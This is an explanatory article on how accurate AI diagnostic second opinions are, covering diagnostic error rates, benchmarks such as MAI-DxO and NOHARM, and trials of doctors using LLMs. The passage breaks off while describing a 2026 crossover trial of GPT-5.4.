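# Forecasts of AI second opinions in medical diagnosis by 2030, and how clinicians oversee them

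## Diagnostic error and what an AI second opinion is

An AI second opinion is a diagnosis, a list of possible diagnoses or a warning that software gives about a particular patient, for a clinician to compare with their own judgement. Keeve Brodman, an American psychiatrist, described an algorithm for diagnosis in 1946, and research groups built diagnostic programs through the 1970s and 1980s, but these had little effect on everyday practice. Interest revived in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. How much such a system could help depends on how often doctors misdiagnose patients without it, and on how much a second doctor's opinion already helps.

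### From symptoms to a diagnosis

A doctor begins with the history, the patient's account of the illness, and an examination. The doctor then draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings. Tests move conditions up or down the list, and it should change again if the patient gets worse or fails to respond to treatment. All of this goes into the electronic health record. At a US workshop reported in the National Academies' *Diagnosis in the Era of Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the health researcher Kenrick Cato observed that vendors build these records for billing, reporting and documentation, not diagnosis.

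Doctors seldom calculate probabilities when they make a diagnosis. In *Can AI Make Medicine More Human?*, Rodman (2024), a physician at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston and a historian of diagnosis, describes how they more quickly match symptoms to groups of diseases they remember. Sudden breathlessness brings to mind one group, which includes a clot in the lung, while breathlessness that has built up over months brings to mind another, which includes heart failure. This shortcut usually works, but it leaves doctors open to anchoring, which means giving early information more weight than what comes later. For instance, emergency doctors are less likely to test for a lung clot if someone has mentioned a history of heart failure.

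*Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the sequence went wrong. A patient who had lived independently came to a Swiss hospital after two weeks of mental decline. A brain scan after a recent fall had suggested vascular dementia, and the emergency team decided against a new scan. The next morning, during physiotherapy, the patient twice froze and twitched. Over the following days, the team did a second scan and a lumbar puncture, but neither explained the decline. A recording of the brain's electrical activity then pointed to epilepsy, and the patient improved rapidly on an epilepsy drug.

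Marx and colleagues traced the causes of error in 52 patients and found several in almost every case. In 77% of cases, doctors considered the correct diagnosis late or not at all. In 60% they ordered a necessary test late or not at all, and in 58% they did not follow up an important examination finding in time. Software that lists possible diagnoses directly addresses the first failure, but it can do little about the third if nobody examines the patient properly or records the findings.

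### Four statistical terms

Suppose that 200 patients arrive with chest pain and that 20 of them have a clot in the lung. A warning program flags 16 of those 20, and also 18 of the 180 patients without a clot. Its *sensitivity*, the share of patients with the disease whom it flags, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, is 162 out of 180, or 90%. Even with these rates, 18 of its 34 warnings are false, because there are nine times as many patients without a clot as with one.

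An *odds ratio* compares the odds of something in two groups. The odds of a flag are 16 to 4 among patients with a clot and 18 to 162 among the rest, which gives an odds ratio of 36. A ratio of 1 would mean that the flag gave no information about whether a patient had a clot. A 95% *confidence interval* (CI) indicates how far chance may have shifted a result. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. Because there are only 20 clots, the interval around the sensitivity of 80% is wide, from about 58% to 92%, so the program might miss as many as two clots in five or as few as one in twelve.

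### How often diagnoses go wrong

A diagnostic error is a diagnosis that is missed, wrong or late, given the information that was available. Some definitions are wider. The National Academies' definition, quoted in *From diagnostic errors to diagnostic excellence in emergency care* (Mahajan, 2024), also counts a failure to communicate the diagnosis to the patient.

The most careful count of diagnostic errors among outpatients comes from England. In *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, two trained general practitioners at each of 21 practices independently read the notes of 100 randomly chosen adult consultations from 2013–2014. They agreed on a possible, likely or certain missed opportunity in 89 of 2,057 consultations, or 4.3% (95% CI 3.6–5.2), and rated 37% of these as causing moderate to severe avoidable harm. *Factors and impact of physicians'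 diagnostic errors in malpractice claims in Japan* gives the usual American figure, 5.08% or about 12 million adults a year, which *Missed diagnostic opportunities and English general practice* traces to the combined data of three observational studies. The two percentages measure different risks, because the English one is per consultation and the American one is per adult per year. Someone who sees a doctor five times a year runs the English risk five times.

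The evidence on emergency departments is weaker. A 2022 report for the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) suggested that American emergency departments may misdiagnose more than 7.4 million patients a year and that 2.6 million suffer an adverse event. The misdiagnoses would amount to about 5% of the roughly 140 million annual visits that Mahajan cites. However, *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* points out that the report extrapolated its totals from four small studies, all from outside the United States. Ten professional organisations in emergency medicine also objected to the report's sources and its interpretation of the data, according to *Online public response to emergency department diagnostic error report*. The 5% is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

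The rate appears to be higher on hospital wards. Marx and colleagues had two internists read the records of 347 randomly ordered patients whom five Swiss hospitals had admitted to general medicine in 2022. They found at least one error in 52 patients (15%, 95% CI 11.6–19.1). The errors harmed 43 of the 52, including five who suffered major harm (death, permanent disability or a threat to life). Patients with a psychiatric or cognitive disorder had about twice the odds of an error (odds ratio 2.2, 95% CI 1.2–4.1). Thirty of the 52 patients with an error had such a disorder, compared with 115 of the 295 without an error. Taking a history is often hardest with these patients, which will also be a problem for software that relies on the history.

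A recent American study of medical inpatients at a single hospital used similar methods and found a diagnostic error rate of 7%. Marx and colleagues attribute the gap to their review process and their broader definition, which included missed opportunities even when no final diagnosis was reached. Their sample also had a higher proportion of patients with cognitive and psychiatric disorders than the hospitals' medical admissions as a whole. Selection matters even more for the often-quoted figure of 23%, which comes from 2,428 patients who had died in hospital or moved to intensive care, a group in which errors are bound to be more common. For an ordinary medical ward, 7% to 15% is a fair working range.

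All these numbers depend on the judgement of doctors reading old notes. *Accuracy of the Safer Dx Instrument to Identify Diagnostic Errors* reports that such reviewers consistently show low agreement and that the notes often lack the detail they need. The two Swiss reviewers, working separately, both saw an error in only 18 patients. They identified most of the other cases by discussing the 48 records on which they had differed. In *Medical errors in primary care clinics*, reviewers found diagnostic errors in 3.6% of records from Malaysian clinics but could not reach a conclusion about 61.9%. A hospital that wants to show that a tool has reduced errors will face the same difficulty, so it needs to define diagnostic error and choose its reviewers before it introduces the tool.

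### Which diagnoses are non-trivial

A non-trivial diagnosis is one on which competent clinicians could reasonably disagree, or which doctors often miss or make late. Erysipelas of the leg, a common skin infection, is a trivial diagnosis. It typically produces a hot, red, well-defined patch and a fever, and most doctors recognise it on sight, so a second opinion would add nothing. Necrotising fasciitis of the leg is a non-trivial diagnosis. This infection destroys the tissue under the skin and can kill within days, but in its first hours it can look much the same as erysipelas.

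One of the Swiss patients had a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters, a fever and a racing heart. The doctors diagnosed erysipelas and gave antibiotics. When the patient's blood pressure fell during the night, they suspected a lung clot, and surgeons did not operate for necrotising fasciitis until the next morning. A second reader who asked what else could explain the blisters might have changed the outcome. The diagnosis a patient receives depends as much on how the disease presents as on the disease itself, so a tool's average accuracy over all patients is a poor measure of its value in the cases that need it.

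### What a second doctor's opinion achieves

Second opinions from human doctors often change a patient's diagnosis or care. Rodman collected the published figures in *Towards an AI Second Opinion*, a lecture to physicians. When patients seek a second opinion themselves, the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis changes in 10% to 62% of cases, depending on the study. A second pathologist reviewing tissue samples usually finds major discrepancies in 1.3% to 14.7% of them. In a small study of internal medicine in Utrecht, the second doctor made a new diagnosis in 13% of patients and proposed a new treatment in 56%, and 28% of patients said their symptoms improved.

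The gap between 13% and 56% is instructive. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Consilium* that a second opinion can expose missing information, reorder the possible diagnoses or alter the plan without changing the diagnosis. They add that clinicians cannot always establish which of the two opinions was more accurate, so a change is weaker evidence that the first opinion was wrong than it may seem. Patients who seek a second opinion are also unusual, often with long or puzzling illnesses, so there is little reason to expect similar rates on an ordinary ward.

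Access is the main limit on second opinions. At the National Academies workshop, Jonathan Chen, a physician at Stanford, described referring a patient with an overactive thyroid to a specialist whose next free appointment was three months away. An emergency department may have no specialist to ask and no time to wait for one. A second opinion also requires someone to doubt the first diagnosis, and a doctor who has anchored on a wrong answer feels no doubt. Online services may lower the practical barriers. Eddy's *Virtual second opinions are popular but wariness persists on AI diagnosis tools* describes a survey in which respondents were far more likely to follow through if they could get the opinion online, though nearly four in ten had reservations about a provider that used AI. The Clinic by Cleveland Clinic, which ran the survey, sells online second opinions, so the first finding warrants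 some caution.

### The kinds of tool

Five kinds of software now offer diagnostic advice, and they differ in what the clinician has to supply.

| Kind of tool | What goes in | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Image-reading software | A scan, photograph or tissue slide | A marked area, a score, or a finding of disease present or absent |
| Symptom-based diagnosis software (Isabel, DXplain) | Symptoms, signs and results, entered item by item | A list of possible diagnoses |
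| General LLM (ChatGPT) | A question, case summary or notes in ordinary language; often images too | A written answer, usually a list of diagnoses with reasons |
| LLM that cites retrieved literature (OpenEvidence) | A typed question, to which the software adds passages from a search of medical publications | A written answer with references to open and check |
| Warning built into the patient record (sepsis alerts) | Vital signs, laboratory results and other data already on file | An alert or risk score that appears unasked |

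Image-reading software is narrow. Michael Howell of Google Health told the workshop that this generation of AI, which clinics have used to detect diabetic eye disease and screen for lung cancer, needs new data and retraining for every new condition. Symptom-based programs cover more conditions but take more work to use. An analysis with INTERNIST-1, a program from 1970s Pittsburgh, could take more than an hour because someone had to enter every detail of the case, according to Harvard Medical School's *If AI Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors*. The early successes were in small domains. Rodman cites AAPHelp, a program for acute abdominal pain. In a trial at several hospitals, operations that found nothing wrong fell by almost half.

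LLMs removed the chore of data entry but introduced hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact. Opening the retrieved references helps a doctor catch these, but a real paper may not support the sentence that cites it, or may concern patients unlike the doctor's own. Built-in warnings require no effort from the clinician. However, Rodman says the narrow algorithms behind them often performed far worse in hospitals than their developers had expected.

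Some uses of these tools are not second opinions. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that doctors use OpenEvidence both to ask specific medical questions and to try out ideas in a diagnostic dialogue. A doctor is asking for a second opinion when they describe a particular patient and ask what might be wrong, but not when they look up the usual dose of a drug. Counts of users rarely separate these two uses.

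### Manrai and Rodman's proposal

Doctors who type a case into a chatbot do so when they happen to think of it, and usually don't note it in the medical record. In the health news outlet STAT, Raj Manrai, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Rodman argued for a more orderly second-opinion service run by hospitals. Their case rests on an estimate that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year, and that about 15 diseases, many of them common, account for half of the serious harm. The estimate does not measure how much of the harm a second opinion would prevent.

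Rodman's own essay of 2024 has the doctor request the opinion as an order in the electronic record, much as one orders a blood test. The fullest description of the steps is second-hand, in *Clinical Decision-Making Enhanced by AI-Powered Second Opinion Service*, a web summary of the STAT article:

1. The treating doctor enters a question about the patient.
2. The AI system analyses the patient's data and drafts its recommendations.
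3. A person checks the draft for errors before it enters the record.
4. The treating doctor considers the opinion and is free to reject it.

Part of Rodman's confidence comes from the case of one of his patients, who died. He and his team had treated the patient for endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. He later gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, his summary of the case as he had understood it at the time. The model ranked endocarditis second, after the correct diagnosis, an infection with *Mycobacterium bovis*, a relative of the tuberculosis bacterium. The result is striking, but it is only one case, and Rodman chose it because he already knew he had been wrong. A working service would also review many patients whose first diagnosis was right, and each needless alternative it suggested could lead to more tests.

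Rodman does not settle which patients should get an opinion, when in their care they should get it, or how a hospital should monitor the output. One hazard he lists is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. The proposal's remedy is human oversight, in which a person with the time, information and authority to overrule the AI reviews what it does. The plan gives this role to the checker in step 3 and the treating doctor in step 4. A checker who cannot see the patient's full record can catch an implausible diagnosis but will struggle to notice one that is plausible and wrong.

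## Checking how accurate the tool is on hard cases

A hospital can test an AI tool on past patients before any clinician sees its advice. The results mean little unless the cases resemble those the tool will be used on and doctors establish the correct diagnoses independently. The graders must also not know which answers came from software, and the cases must not have been in the model's training data.

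### Setting up a fair test

Testing a tool only on hard cases hides its false alarms. A tool that suggested a rare cancer for every tired patient, for example, would score well on a set of rare cancers. The test set therefore also needs patients whose first diagnosis was right and patients with nothing seriously wrong. A random sample of the hospital's own records includes both, but the hospital should still report the score on non-trivial diagnoses separately.

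The reference diagnosis is the one the test counts as correct. The correct diagnosis often becomes clear only later, so the doctors who set the reference should read the whole record, including follow-up visits, without seeing the tool's answer. Graders then compare each answer with the reference. To hide from graders whether an LLM or a doctor wrote an answer, the test has to remove names and make the lists look alike, because LLMs tend to write long, tidy lists and doctors tend to write in abbreviations.

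Training-data contamination occurs when a model's training text contains the test cases or discussions of them. The model may then recall the answer instead of working it out. Published cases carry the greatest risk. A tester can look for contamination by comparing scores on cases published before and after the model's training cutoff, and can largely avoid it by using unpublished cases.

### o1 on 76 emergency patients

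One test on real patients took most of these precautions. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared two OpenAI models with two doctors on emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Manrai and Rodman, who proposed the second-opinion service, are among the senior authors. The stronger model was o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Some summaries, including one by M3 Global Research, credit the result to o1-preview, an earlier version used only on written cases.

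*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the study's preprint, describes the procedure. The team randomly selected 80 patients who came to the emergency department during a two-week period and were then admitted to a medical ward or intensive care. The final paper reports on 76 of them. For each patient, the team copied the notes available at triage (when a nurse decided how urgent the case was), after an emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission. From these notes, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished their training) each listed up to five diagnoses.

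Two other doctors had read every patient's full record and agreed on the final diagnosis. Software then reduced each list to plain disease names and spelled out the abbreviations. The same two doctors scored the lists from 0 to 5, where 4 or 5 meant the list contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one doctor answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

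| Notes available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one for 51 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. With so few patients, the 95% confidence interval around o1's 67% runs from about 56% to 77%. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two moments, and on admission o1 led the better physician by just two patients. The grading was also imprecise, since the two graders initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists and settled the rest by discussion.

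The most important limit of the comparison is that o1 read notes people had written. Even at triage, the text included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. The emergency doctor's notes added the history, the examination and the doctor's reasoning, and the admission notes contained another doctor's assessment and plan. People had already decided what to ask, what to examine and what to write down. The comparison was fair in that the two physicians worked from the same text as o1, but they could not see or question the patient. It also doesn't show how well o1 would do when the notes omit the key finding.

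Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Emergency doctors often have to decide whom to treat first and whom to admit, which may matter more than naming the disease. Every patient in the sample was ill enough to be admitted, so the experiment did not measure how many needless alternative diagnoses o1 would have suggested for patients whom doctors sent home.

### o1-preview on written cases

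The team's other five experiments used written patient cases, or vignettes, and compared o1-preview's results with those from earlier studies. The largest set came from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which publishes difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital with an expert's reasoning and the final diagnosis.

| Cases | o1-preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 143 published NEJM cases | Correct diagnosis on the list in 78.3%, ranked first in 52% | On 70 of the cases, exact or very close in 88.6%, against 72.9% for GPT-4 |
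| 20 teaching cases, graded on written reasoning | Perfect score on 78 of 80 answers | GPT-4 47 of 80, attending physicians 28 of 80, doctors in training 16 of 72 |
| 5 cases on treatment and next steps | Median score 89% | GPT-4 42%, doctors with GPT-4 41%, doctors with their usual resources 34% |
| 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | Median score 97% | GPT-4 92%, doctors with GPT-4 76%, doctors with their usual resources 74% |
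| 5 cases on estimating probabilities | Similar to GPT-4 | Estimates from 553 clinicians varied far more |

o1-preview's lead was widest on treatment and next steps. On the six unpublished cases, none of the differences reached statistical significance, although the lead over doctors with their usual resources came close (20 percentage points, 95% CI −0.4 to 40.9). The teaching cases produced a less flattering result as well. When the team counted the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor must consider at the outset, o1-preview did not do significantly better than GPT-4 or the doctors. For a second opinion this matters more than the near-perfect reasoning scores, which reward good documentation.

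The team also checked whether o1-preview did better on cases it could have seen in training. Its training data ended in October 2023, and it listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the NEJM cases published before then and 73.5% of those published afterwards. Chance could easily explain the gap (P = 0.59), but the percentages imply only 34 later cases, too few to rule out that memory raised the earlier score by ten percentage points or more. The emergency patients are better evidence on this point, since nobody had published their records.

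### How MAI-DxO asks, tests and counts costs

In all these experiments, the model received the facts in a finished write-up. A doctor has to find them. Microsoft built a test of that skill, which Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe. They took 304 NEJM cases from 2017 to 2025 and hid most of each one. A doctor or an AI system then works through a case as follows:

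1. The player receives two or three sentences about the patient.
2. The player asks questions, orders specific tests or commits to a diagnosis.
3. A "gatekeeper", a language model with access to the full case, supplies only the finding requested. If the published case lacks it, the gatekeeper invents a plausible result.
4. The program adds up the bill. Each round of questions counts as a visit and costs $300, and the price of each test comes from the 2023 price list of a large US health system.
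5. Once the player commits, another language model acts as judge. It scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 counts as correct.

The gatekeeper invents results for missing tests to avoid giving accidental hints. In early trials, it answered "not available" when a case lacked a test, so the player could infer that the test was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Physicians who checked 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged eight as potentially problematic but judged that none gave away the diagnosis. Microsoft's doctors also graded 112 of the answers and disagreed with the judge on five.

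MAI-DxO (Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator), one of the systems tested, is a set of instructions that makes an existing language model play five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another picks up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth looks for cheaper ways to get the same information, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. The roles debate and agree on the next step. In one version, the system also tracks the running cost and can cancel a test after seeing its price.

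MAI-DxO worked as intended in one case, where a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests, then confirmed the answer with a test for toxic alcohols, at a cost of $795.

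Across all 304 cases, o3 alone diagnosed 78.6% correctly, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. With MAI-DxO's roles and no budget limit, it diagnosed 81.9% correctly for $4,735, and a version that tracked costs reached 79.9% for about $2,400. The most accurate version, which ran several panels and combined their answers, reached 85.5% for $7,184.

The claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors rests on a comparison with 21 doctors, who averaged 19.9% at a cost of $2,963 per case. The best of them reached 41%. They were experienced generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and they attempted only the 56 newest cases. Microsoft barred them from using search engines, language models and any other online source of medical information, because the NEJM cases and their answers are online. Doctors would normally use such sources on a baffling case. They also could not consult a colleague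 or refer the patient to a specialist, as many of them would have done in practice.

### The 2026 version of the MAI-DxO study

*Science* published a peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) quotes its main results. This version used a newer model, let the doctors use reference materials and added 325 patients from MIMIC-IV-ED, a research collection of emergency records from Beth Israel Deaconess.

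| | 2025 preprint | 2026 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying model | o3 | GPT-5 |
| Model alone, NEJM cases | 78.6% | 78.9% |
| MAI-DxO, NEJM cases | 79.9% to 85.5%, depending on version | 83.2% |
| Doctors without references, NEJM cases | 19.9% | 22% |
| Doctors with references, NEJM cases | Not tested | 36.1% |
| MAI-DxO, emergency cases | Not tested | 80.3% |
| Doctors, emergency cases | Not tested | 46.8% |

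The software's lead over doctors was smaller in the fairer comparison, in which the doctors could use reference materials. MAI-DxO was about 2.3 times as accurate as these doctors on the NEJM cases and 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases, which are closer to ordinary hospital work. Access to references was associated with a gain of about 14 percentage points in the doctors' accuracy. The five roles added much less to GPT-5. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, says they raised accuracy by about four points on the NEJM cases and cut the estimated cost of $8,400 per case by about $3,000. On the emergency cases, the roles made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. They helped Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, far more, raising its accuracy from 46.4% to nearly 69%. A hospital choosing between products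 should therefore first ask which model each one runs on.

The emergency cases also have problems. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the researchers chose patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out those who went straight to intensive care. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases, they corrected the reference diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed cases have the same error rate, nearly one in five of their reference diagnoses is wrong, and some answers marked as mistakes may have been right.

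Microsoft also reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost between a third and a half as much as the doctors' tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* notes that these are estimates, not savings that any hospital has achieved. The new study still compared the software with generalists working alone, and an AI agent still supplied the patient's answers. A real patient may forget a symptom, misunderstand the question or mention something that nobody asked about.

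### Measuring harm with NOHARM

An accurate diagnosis can still come with dangerous advice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark (a standard set of test cases) to measure this, and they have since added models tested in May and June 2026. The benchmark is based on 100 real cases in which a doctor wrote to a specialist for advice. Unlike polished journal cases, these keep the gaps and distractions of the original messages.

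For each case, physicians listed the actions a doctor could plausibly take, 4,249 across all cases. Specialists rated whether each action would do more good than harm, and how severe the harm could be. A tool can fail by recommending something harmful, such as a drug that is unsafe for the patient (an error of commission), or by leaving out something the patient needs, such as an urgent test (an error of omission).

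The 20 main general models and four clinical tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Doing nothing would have carried a risk of severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system was only moderately safer than giving no advice. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. They make human oversight harder, because a doctor can check every recommendation, find them all sound, and still not notice that a needed test was left out.

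The benchmark's overall score combines *precision*, the share of a tool's recommendations that are appropriate, with *recall*, the share of the appropriate actions that it recommends. Suppose a patient needs ten actions and a tool recommends six, five of them appropriate. Its precision is 5 out of 6, or 83%, and its recall is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The combined score, called F1, is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, which gives 62.5%. Wu and colleagues also give more weight to errors that could cause more serious harm. Nearly every system had lower recall than precision.

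The four clinical tools, which retrieve medical literature before answering, had the lowest rates of severe error and did better as a group than the best general models. Prompts that encouraged complete answers improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse. Every system scored lower when physicians changed details of a case that should not have affected the advice. A tool that passes on one version of a case may therefore fail on another doctor's account of the same patient.

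NOHARM has the most direct contamination check of the tests described here. Wu and colleagues published some cases and kept the rest private. They deliberately exposed two models to the published cases, and both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. None of the tested systems showed this pattern. However, experts judged the potential harm, and no patient acted on the advice. The benchmark also covers treatment and follow-up, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a tool is bad at diagnosis.

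### AI Consilium and opinions from several specialties

In October 2026, Bokov and colleagues tested whether LLMs could produce the kind of second opinion a group of specialists gives. For each of 300 published NEJM cases, a model wrote a separate opinion in the role of each relevant specialist, then passed the opinions to a simulated meeting that reviewed and revised them into a single report. Eight models did this twice, once writing freely and once following a set structure.

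Physicians rated reports on 110 of the cases, and the researchers used these ratings to calibrate an AI judge. The judge then scored 3,040 reports on the other 190 cases. The scores covered the diagnosis and whether the report stuck to the facts of the case, put the most urgent problem first, proposed a sensible plan and was safe.

The choice of model affected quality more than the format did. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, came first on every measure. Seven of the eight models did better overall with the set structure. The clearest gain was in the management plan, which scored about 12% higher. The final structured reports scored higher than the main specialist's opinion on all five criteria that applied to both.

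That last result could be due to the discussion between specialists or to the longer process behind the final report, which gave more chances to correct mistakes. One model rereading its own answer several times might do as well. Bokov and colleagues acknowledge this problem in earlier research and cite a large comparison in which systems of several AI agents used more than ten times as much text as single models but were only moderately more accurate. They also warn that pressure to agree can silence a correct minority view. In addition, the cases come from a dataset published in 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

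### The lag between tested and current models

Brodeur and colleagues submitted their paper to *Science* in June 2025. The journal accepted it in February 2026 and published it at the end of April, almost 17 months after OpenAI released o1. Newer models had replaced o1 by then, as Brodeur and colleagues note. Similarly, the October 2026 paper on MAI-DxO gives its main results for GPT-5, while AI Consilium appeared that month with results for GPT-5.6-Sol.

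A published score may therefore understate what current models can do, but the size of the improvement is hard to predict. On the same 70 NEJM cases, o1-preview scored about 16 percentage points higher than GPT-4. But on Microsoft's 304 cases, GPT-5 alone scored almost exactly the same as o3 alone, although details of the test may have changed between the two versions. A newer model from the same company will probably do at least as well on average, but it would be unwise to assume, without repeating the test, that it has also improved on a specific weakness such as missing dangerous diagnoses.

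Evidence about doctors using these tools is often older still. In the April 2026 paper, every result for doctors with AI help came from earlier trials of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Researchers have to choose a model before they recruit anyone for a trial, then wait for the doctors to finish their cases or the patients to recover.

The product a hospital buys may also behave differently from the model that researchers tested. When Wu and colleagues entered a subset of their cases by hand into commercial products, the scores were lower than those from automated tests in every comparison they could make. The tests took place on different dates, which may explain part of the difference. A buyer should ask the vendor for the exact model version and settings behind any published score, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

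### What a good score justifies

A high score on a fair test justifies trying the tool on the hospital's own patients. The safest way to start is a silent run, in which the software produces opinions that clinicians do not see. The hospital can then count the useful suggestions and false alarms across its usual mix of easy and hard cases. It could not have counted false alarms using the NEJM cases, because none of those patients was healthy or had a harmless condition.

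The score does not justify using the tool on types of patients or information that the test left out. Brodeur and colleagues tested only text from internal and emergency medicine, so their result is weak evidence of how well a model would handle surgical cases or interpret a scan. A model's score alone also cannot show that doctors will diagnose better with its help. GPT-4 scored 92% by itself on the unpublished cases, but doctors with access to it scored 76%, barely more than those without it.

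Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan a study in which consenting patients will talk to MAI-DxO directly while receiving their normal care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This would address one of the remaining gaps, because the system will have to take the history from a person who is ill. However, Brodeur's emergency patients and the MIMIC-IV-ED records also came from Beth Israel Deaconess, so a good result would still need repeating at other hospitals.

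## Testing whether doctors diagnose better with the tool

To test whether doctors diagnose better with a tool, researchers run randomised trials, in which they assign access to it at random. The main trials so far use vignettes (written patient cases), so many doctors can diagnose the same patient and the graders already know the correct diagnosis.

### Why an accurate tool may not help its user

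A doctor might diagnose 60 of 100 cases correctly without help, while a tool diagnoses 80 correctly. If both are right in 55 cases, then only the tool is right in 25, only the doctor is right in 5, and both are wrong in 15. The tool could therefore correct at most 25 of the doctor's errors, and it could lead the doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis in 5 cases.

If the doctor adopts the tool's answer in 8 of the 25 cases where only the tool was right and in 2 of the 5 where only the doctor was right, the final score is 60 + 8 − 2, or 66. The tool was 20 points more accurate than the doctor but raised the doctor's score by only 6. A doctor who always recognised the better answer would have scored 85, higher than the doctor or the tool alone.

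The gain from using the tool depends on how often it is right when the doctor is wrong, and on whether the doctor can recognize those cases. A tool that succeeds and fails on the same cases as the doctor adds nothing, even if its score is high. A doctor can even do worse with a good tool, if they change correct diagnoses to wrong ones more often than the reverse.

### How a vignette trial measures the difference

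A typical trial runs as follows:

1. Researchers recruit doctors and choose cases with an established diagnosis.
2. They assign each doctor at random to work with the tool or without it. In a crossover trial, every doctor does some cases each way.
3. Both groups may use their usual resources, such as search engines and medical reference sites.
4. The doctors write down their diagnoses, and often their reasons and next steps, while the software times them.
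5. Graders who don't know which group an answer came from score it.

Most trials bar the comparison group from using any LLM, so they test whether an LLM helps doctors more than a search engine does. They don't test whether a product the hospital would pay for helps more than the chatbot its doctors already use.

A narrow score counts only the final diagnosis. A broader score also gives points for sensible alternatives, evidence and next steps, so it can detect improvements that the narrow score misses.

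Time per case in a vignette trial is hard to interpret because it leaves out the time a doctor on a ward spends gathering the facts. A trial that gives doctors an hour of training will also overstate the tool's benefit at a hospital where staff get no training.

### Goh and colleagues' trial of GPT-4

Brodeur and colleagues' scores for doctors using GPT-4 on unpublished diagnostic cases come from a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine an hour to work through up to six cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Doctors earned points for the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

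The median score was 76.3% with GPT-4 and 73.7% without it. After adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points (95% CI −4 to 8), so the trial could not rule out a small harm or a useful gain. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%, but Bokov and colleagues describe that result as exploratory, meaning it was not the trial's main comparison.

There are several possible reasons why the doctors gained so little from a model that outscored them:

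- **Poor prompting.** The doctors had no training in how to question GPT-4. The researchers, by contrast, gave it the whole case with a prompt they had prepared carefully.
- **Anchoring.** A doctor who already favours one diagnosis may ask only about that one, or skim the answer for support.
- **Distrust.** GPT-4 was less than a year old, and many doctors knew that it could invent facts.
- **Scoring that favours the model.** GPT-4 can list every finding for and against a diagnosis in seconds. A doctor with four cases still to do may leave out whatever seems obvious.

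Each explanation has a different remedy. If the problem is prompting, training should help. If it is anchoring, showing the AI's opinion at a different moment might help. If it is the scoring, part of the 16-point gap between GPT-4 and the doctors who used it does not reflect a difference in diagnostic skill. The trial could not separate these explanations, but later trials offer some clues.

Two of the later trials found clearer benefits. In 2025, Goh and colleagues published a trial of GPT-4 on decisions about patient care. Doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, according to Bokov and colleagues. In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* on 70 clinicians who saw an AI opinion either before or after forming their own. Clinicians did better with either order than with usual resources.

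### GPT-5.4 and requests for specialist advice

In April 2026, Wu and colleagues ran a crossover trial with the cases from NOHARM, their benchmark of requests for specialist advice. The participants were 101 American attending physicians, nearly all in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote a plan for six cases, two under each of three conditions:

- **Conventional resources:** internet search and medical references, but no AI.
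- **AI-assisted:** a chat window with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model.
- **Any resource:** whatever the physician liked, including chatbots and commercial clinical AI.

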